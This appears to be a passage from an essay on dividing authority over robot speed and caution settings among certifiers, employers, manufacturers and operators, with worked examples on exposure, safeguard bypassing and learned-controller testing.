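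However, the test is about who should pay, and it relies on payment giving that party a reason to prevent injuries. The employer may be able to move the rack for 500 euros but have little reason to do so if the insurer covers the injuries. The test also adds up costs regardless of who bears them. A speed that earns a company 12,000 euros and costs a passer-by 10,000 lowers the total cost, but the passer-by gets nothing from it unless somebody pays compensation.

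### The certifier gains nothing from speed

People who walk past a robot arm have no say in its speed, so someone who doesn't profit from higher output has to act for them. A certifier can therefore protect them better than the employer can, even though certifiers depend on manufacturers' fees.

Thoma gives another reason to let someone with a wider view set the ceiling. Suppose a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Many careful people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral for a single decision. Across 100,000 such decisions, though, staying in the lane would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes 200. Someone who sets the rule for every car can hardly justify the extra 100 deaths. A certifier that approves thousands of robot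 arms is in a similar position, unlike a cautious operator choosing for one bench.

The certifier's weakness is its distance from that bench. It may approve 1.0 metre per second without learning that the night shift leaves a trolley beside the rack. It can partly make up for this by approving a speed only under stated conditions, such as a working scanner and a clear strip of floor. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the firm Wybe Labs, suggests certifying a region of measured behaviour and surroundings rather than a single point, with software monitoring whether the robot stays inside it. If the robot's behaviour drifted out of the region, the robot would lose some of its freedom to act. If the surroundings changed too much, the original certificate would no longer be a valid reference, and somebody would have to recertify the robot or revise the conditions.

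The rules behind certification also change slowly, and the trade unions themselves want a faster way to update them. One answer is to approve changes in advance. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a system that keeps learning doesn't need reassessment under Article 43(4) of the AI Act if the provider determined the changes at the first assessment and documented them. Advance approval works for a slider with ten tested positions, since the certifier has already seen them all, but much less well for a controller that retrains itself. The paper notes that the European Commission hasn't said whether drift counts as "foreseen" when its bounds are known but its path is unpredictable.

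### The manufacturer knows how the controller behaves

A learned controller may move the robot differently at each setting, and only the manufacturer has the training software and enough simulated robots to test hundreds of settings.

Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, show what such testing involves. Their controller for a four-legged Unitree Go2 lets an operator divide a weight between following commands, stability and saving energy. They tested 100 combinations in simulation, each on 1,024 robots for 20 seconds with disturbances. The robots fell in 7.5% of runs on average, with falls concentrated near the most aggressive settings. An employer that tried three or four moderate settings on one robot would probably miss this pattern.

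As with the humanoid controller PCHC, the designers kept some weights fixed, in this case those for posture and for when the feet touch the ground. With this design, 6% of the robots fell in a difficult test, compared with up to 21.8% for the alternatives. The manufacturer therefore has to keep control of part of the balance between speed and caution.

The manufacturer may know what each setting does without knowing which one a particular workplace should use. It sells robots partly on speed and has never seen the workplace. It can also pass on much of its knowledge by publishing the stopping distance or fall rate at each setting. Its expertise therefore supports a duty to measure and disclose, and a power to block settings that are dangerous everywhere, but doesn't give it a good claim to choose between 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second at a particular bench.

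### Dividing the setting

These arguments support different parts of the choice, so one party need not have all of it. In a divided arrangement, the certifier approves a permitted range using the manufacturer's tests, the employer chooses a setting within it, and each operator may move only towards caution. For an arm whose only setting is speed, the rule is short:

*v* = the lowest of *v*_certifier, *v*_employer and *v*_operator

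If the certifier allows 1.0 metre per second, the employer chooses 0.8 and the operator 0.6, the arm runs at 0.6. An employer under pressure can't go above 1.0, and an operator trying to meet a quota can't go above 0.8.

Eide and Holt propose a similar asymmetry for robots whose behaviour has drifted. Confirmed drift automatically narrows what the robot may do, but widening it again requires human review. They reason that an unnecessary restriction reduces output somewhat and is easy to reverse, but an injury may not be. They acknowledge that they have no empirical validation and no tested thresholds.

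The rule should also specify who may raise the speed again. If operators have to call a supervisor to restore the arm's speed after slowing it for a minute, they will stop slowing it. Eide and Holt similarly argue that people who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems. Operators should therefore be able to raise the speed back up to the employer's setting after their own reductions, but not after a colleague's. The production target also has to leave them time to work at the slower speed.

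Most industrial arms don't need outside certification. The divided arrangement would therefore often lack a certifier, the one party in it that is supposed to protect passers-by, unless a buyer asks for certification or the law changes.

### Slower motion and longer exposure

A slower arm spends more time moving for each part. At the bench, it moves for 3 seconds per part at 1.0 metre per second and for 6 seconds at 0.5 metres per second. If the worker reaches into its path at random moments, halving the speed doubles the number of encounters per part.

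Whether that matters depends on how harm grows with speed. If the harm per encounter is proportional to *vⁿ*, and the time spent moving is proportional to 1/*v*, the harm per part is proportional to

*vⁿ* × 1/*v* = *vⁿ*⁻¹

For a free blow, harm might be proportional to the arm's kinetic energy, which makes *n* equal to 2, so halving the speed halves the harm per part. But if the arm presses a hand against a fixture and the force depends on the motors rather than the speed, *n* is close to 0 and halving the speed doubles the harm per part. In practice, a slow arm also gives the worker more time to pull away, which raises *n*.

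The operator's right to slow the arm therefore helps protect against blows but could increase the danger where the arm can trap someone. There, caution means pausing the arm before reaching in, or lowering its force limit. The certifier would have to specify which changes count as caution for each hazard, and the employer would still be the one to remove the fixture.

### A setting so slow that people bypass the scanner

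A slower setting can also cause more injuries if it leads people to bypass safety equipment. Suppose a robot cell with a working scanner has 1 injury in 100 years at a slow setting and 2 at a fast one, and that bypassing the scanner makes either rate ten times higher. Suppose also that people are always behind at the slow setting and so bypass the scanner 30% of the time, compared with 5% at the fast one. The slow setting then has 3.7 injuries in 100 years and the fast one 2.9.

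| Setting | Injuries with the scanner working | Injuries with the scanner bypassed | Total in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Slow | 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 | 3.7 |

In this example, the slow setting is more dangerous if people bypass the scanner more than about 21% of the time. The figures are invented, but the German surveys of bypassed safeguards suggest that the practice is common enough to take seriously.

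An employer could cite bypassed guards to demand a faster speed limit, which would reward it for setting an impossible target. It should first have to lower the target or fix whatever keeps stopping the arm. If people still bypass the guard, the certifier has a good reason to reconsider the range of speeds it allows, because a slow limit doesn't protect people who evade it. Bypassing is less likely when an operator chooses to slow the arm than when a manager imposes a slow setting and keeps the old quota.

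### A robot that has to balance

"Towards caution" has a clear meaning for a fixed arm that can stop safely at any moment. The meaning is less clear for a walking robot, which may fall if it stops mid-stride and whose most stable setting can depend on what it is doing. On the real Go2, Mousa and colleagues found that, compared with an even split, putting most of the weight on stability reduced the body's largest tilt by 59.0% in fast walking but by only 8.7% at slow speeds. In the slow tests, the robot's velocity differed from the command by a root-mean-square average of 2.2 metres per second, a measure that gives extra weight to large errors. If a worker had turned up "stability" on a slow-moving robot, it would have been slightly steadier but would not have kept to its commanded speed.

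The wording of a request also doesn't determine whether following it will make a machine more or less cautious. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) describes adjusting a vehicle's safety limits in response to what people say. Its list of conservative requests includes "Please prioritize safety over speed" and "It should react slower to inputs", though a car that reacts more slowly to the brake pedal isn't safer.

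How a robot acts once it becomes cautious can matter as much as when it becomes cautious. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared responses to a predicted hazard. Retreating let the robot complete substantially more of its tasks than holding still. Making the smallest possible correction left considerably more danger without measurably increasing the number of completed tasks. Eide and Holt describe a robot moving a patient from bed to wheelchair, where withdrawing permission halfway could cause the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. The robot would instead slow down, bring the patient to a supported position and then hand over to a qualified person.

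For balancing robots, the operator should have a button that starts a tested sequence, such as putting down the load, stepping back and standing still, instead of a slider that only lowers a setting. The manufacturer has to design the sequence, and the certifier has to check it from many starting positions. An emergency stop would still be necessary for cases where waiting for the sequence to finish is worse than letting the robot fall.

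### A weight whose effect nobody has measured

The divided arrangement assumes that a certifier can tell which settings are safe enough and that an operator can tell which direction is safer, but neither can if the weight is unmeasured. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* points out that when a preference controls physical force, a wrong preference affects safety as well as quality.

Measuring the effect takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a robot falls in fewer than 1 run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a fall. At one minute each, those runs take 50 hours for each setting. Mousa and colleagues ran five trials for each condition on the real robot. That is reasonable for comparing energy use, but five runs without a fall would be compatible with a true fall rate as high as 45%. Simulation can supply the missing runs only if simulated falls match real ones.

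The effect of a certified weight can also change after approval. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) compared ranked preferences, which put one goal strictly before another, with weighted sums. A weight of 1 gave the best results of the fixed weights tested when the software's step size was 8, but its success rate dropped to 55.6% when the step size was 32. An update that changes such a parameter could therefore invalidate the approval even though the displayed weight stays the same. The paper also found that at very high weights, the robot completed its tasks as often as before only because it had stopped following the preference, so a certifier that measured only task success would approve a control that had no effect.

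*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) suggests acceptable ranges for safety-critical weights, logs of changes to them, and a fallback for unfamiliar states. The criteria in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) require separate safety rules that learning can't bypass and a new safety check after every retraining. These ranges and checks help only after someone has measured how the weights affect the robot's behavior.

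*Certify, Then Select* (2026) tries to make safety depend less on the chosen balance between speed and caution. Its software first checks possible movements against a safety condition, then a separate network called the critic picks the one that best fits the preference. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the critic can be arbitrarily wrong without making a certified step unsafe. An operator could then choose any preference without also setting the level of risk. But for moving hazards, the proof assumes that the hazard doesn't react to the robot. People do react, for example by stepping back from one arm into the path of another. The method also doesn't calibrate errors in predicting the robot's own movements.

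Until such a guarantee covers people who react to the robot, the permitted range should include only settings whose stopping distance, force or fall rate somebody has measured. An employer who wants another setting can ask the manufacturer to test it, and can run the robot at a measured one in the meantime.
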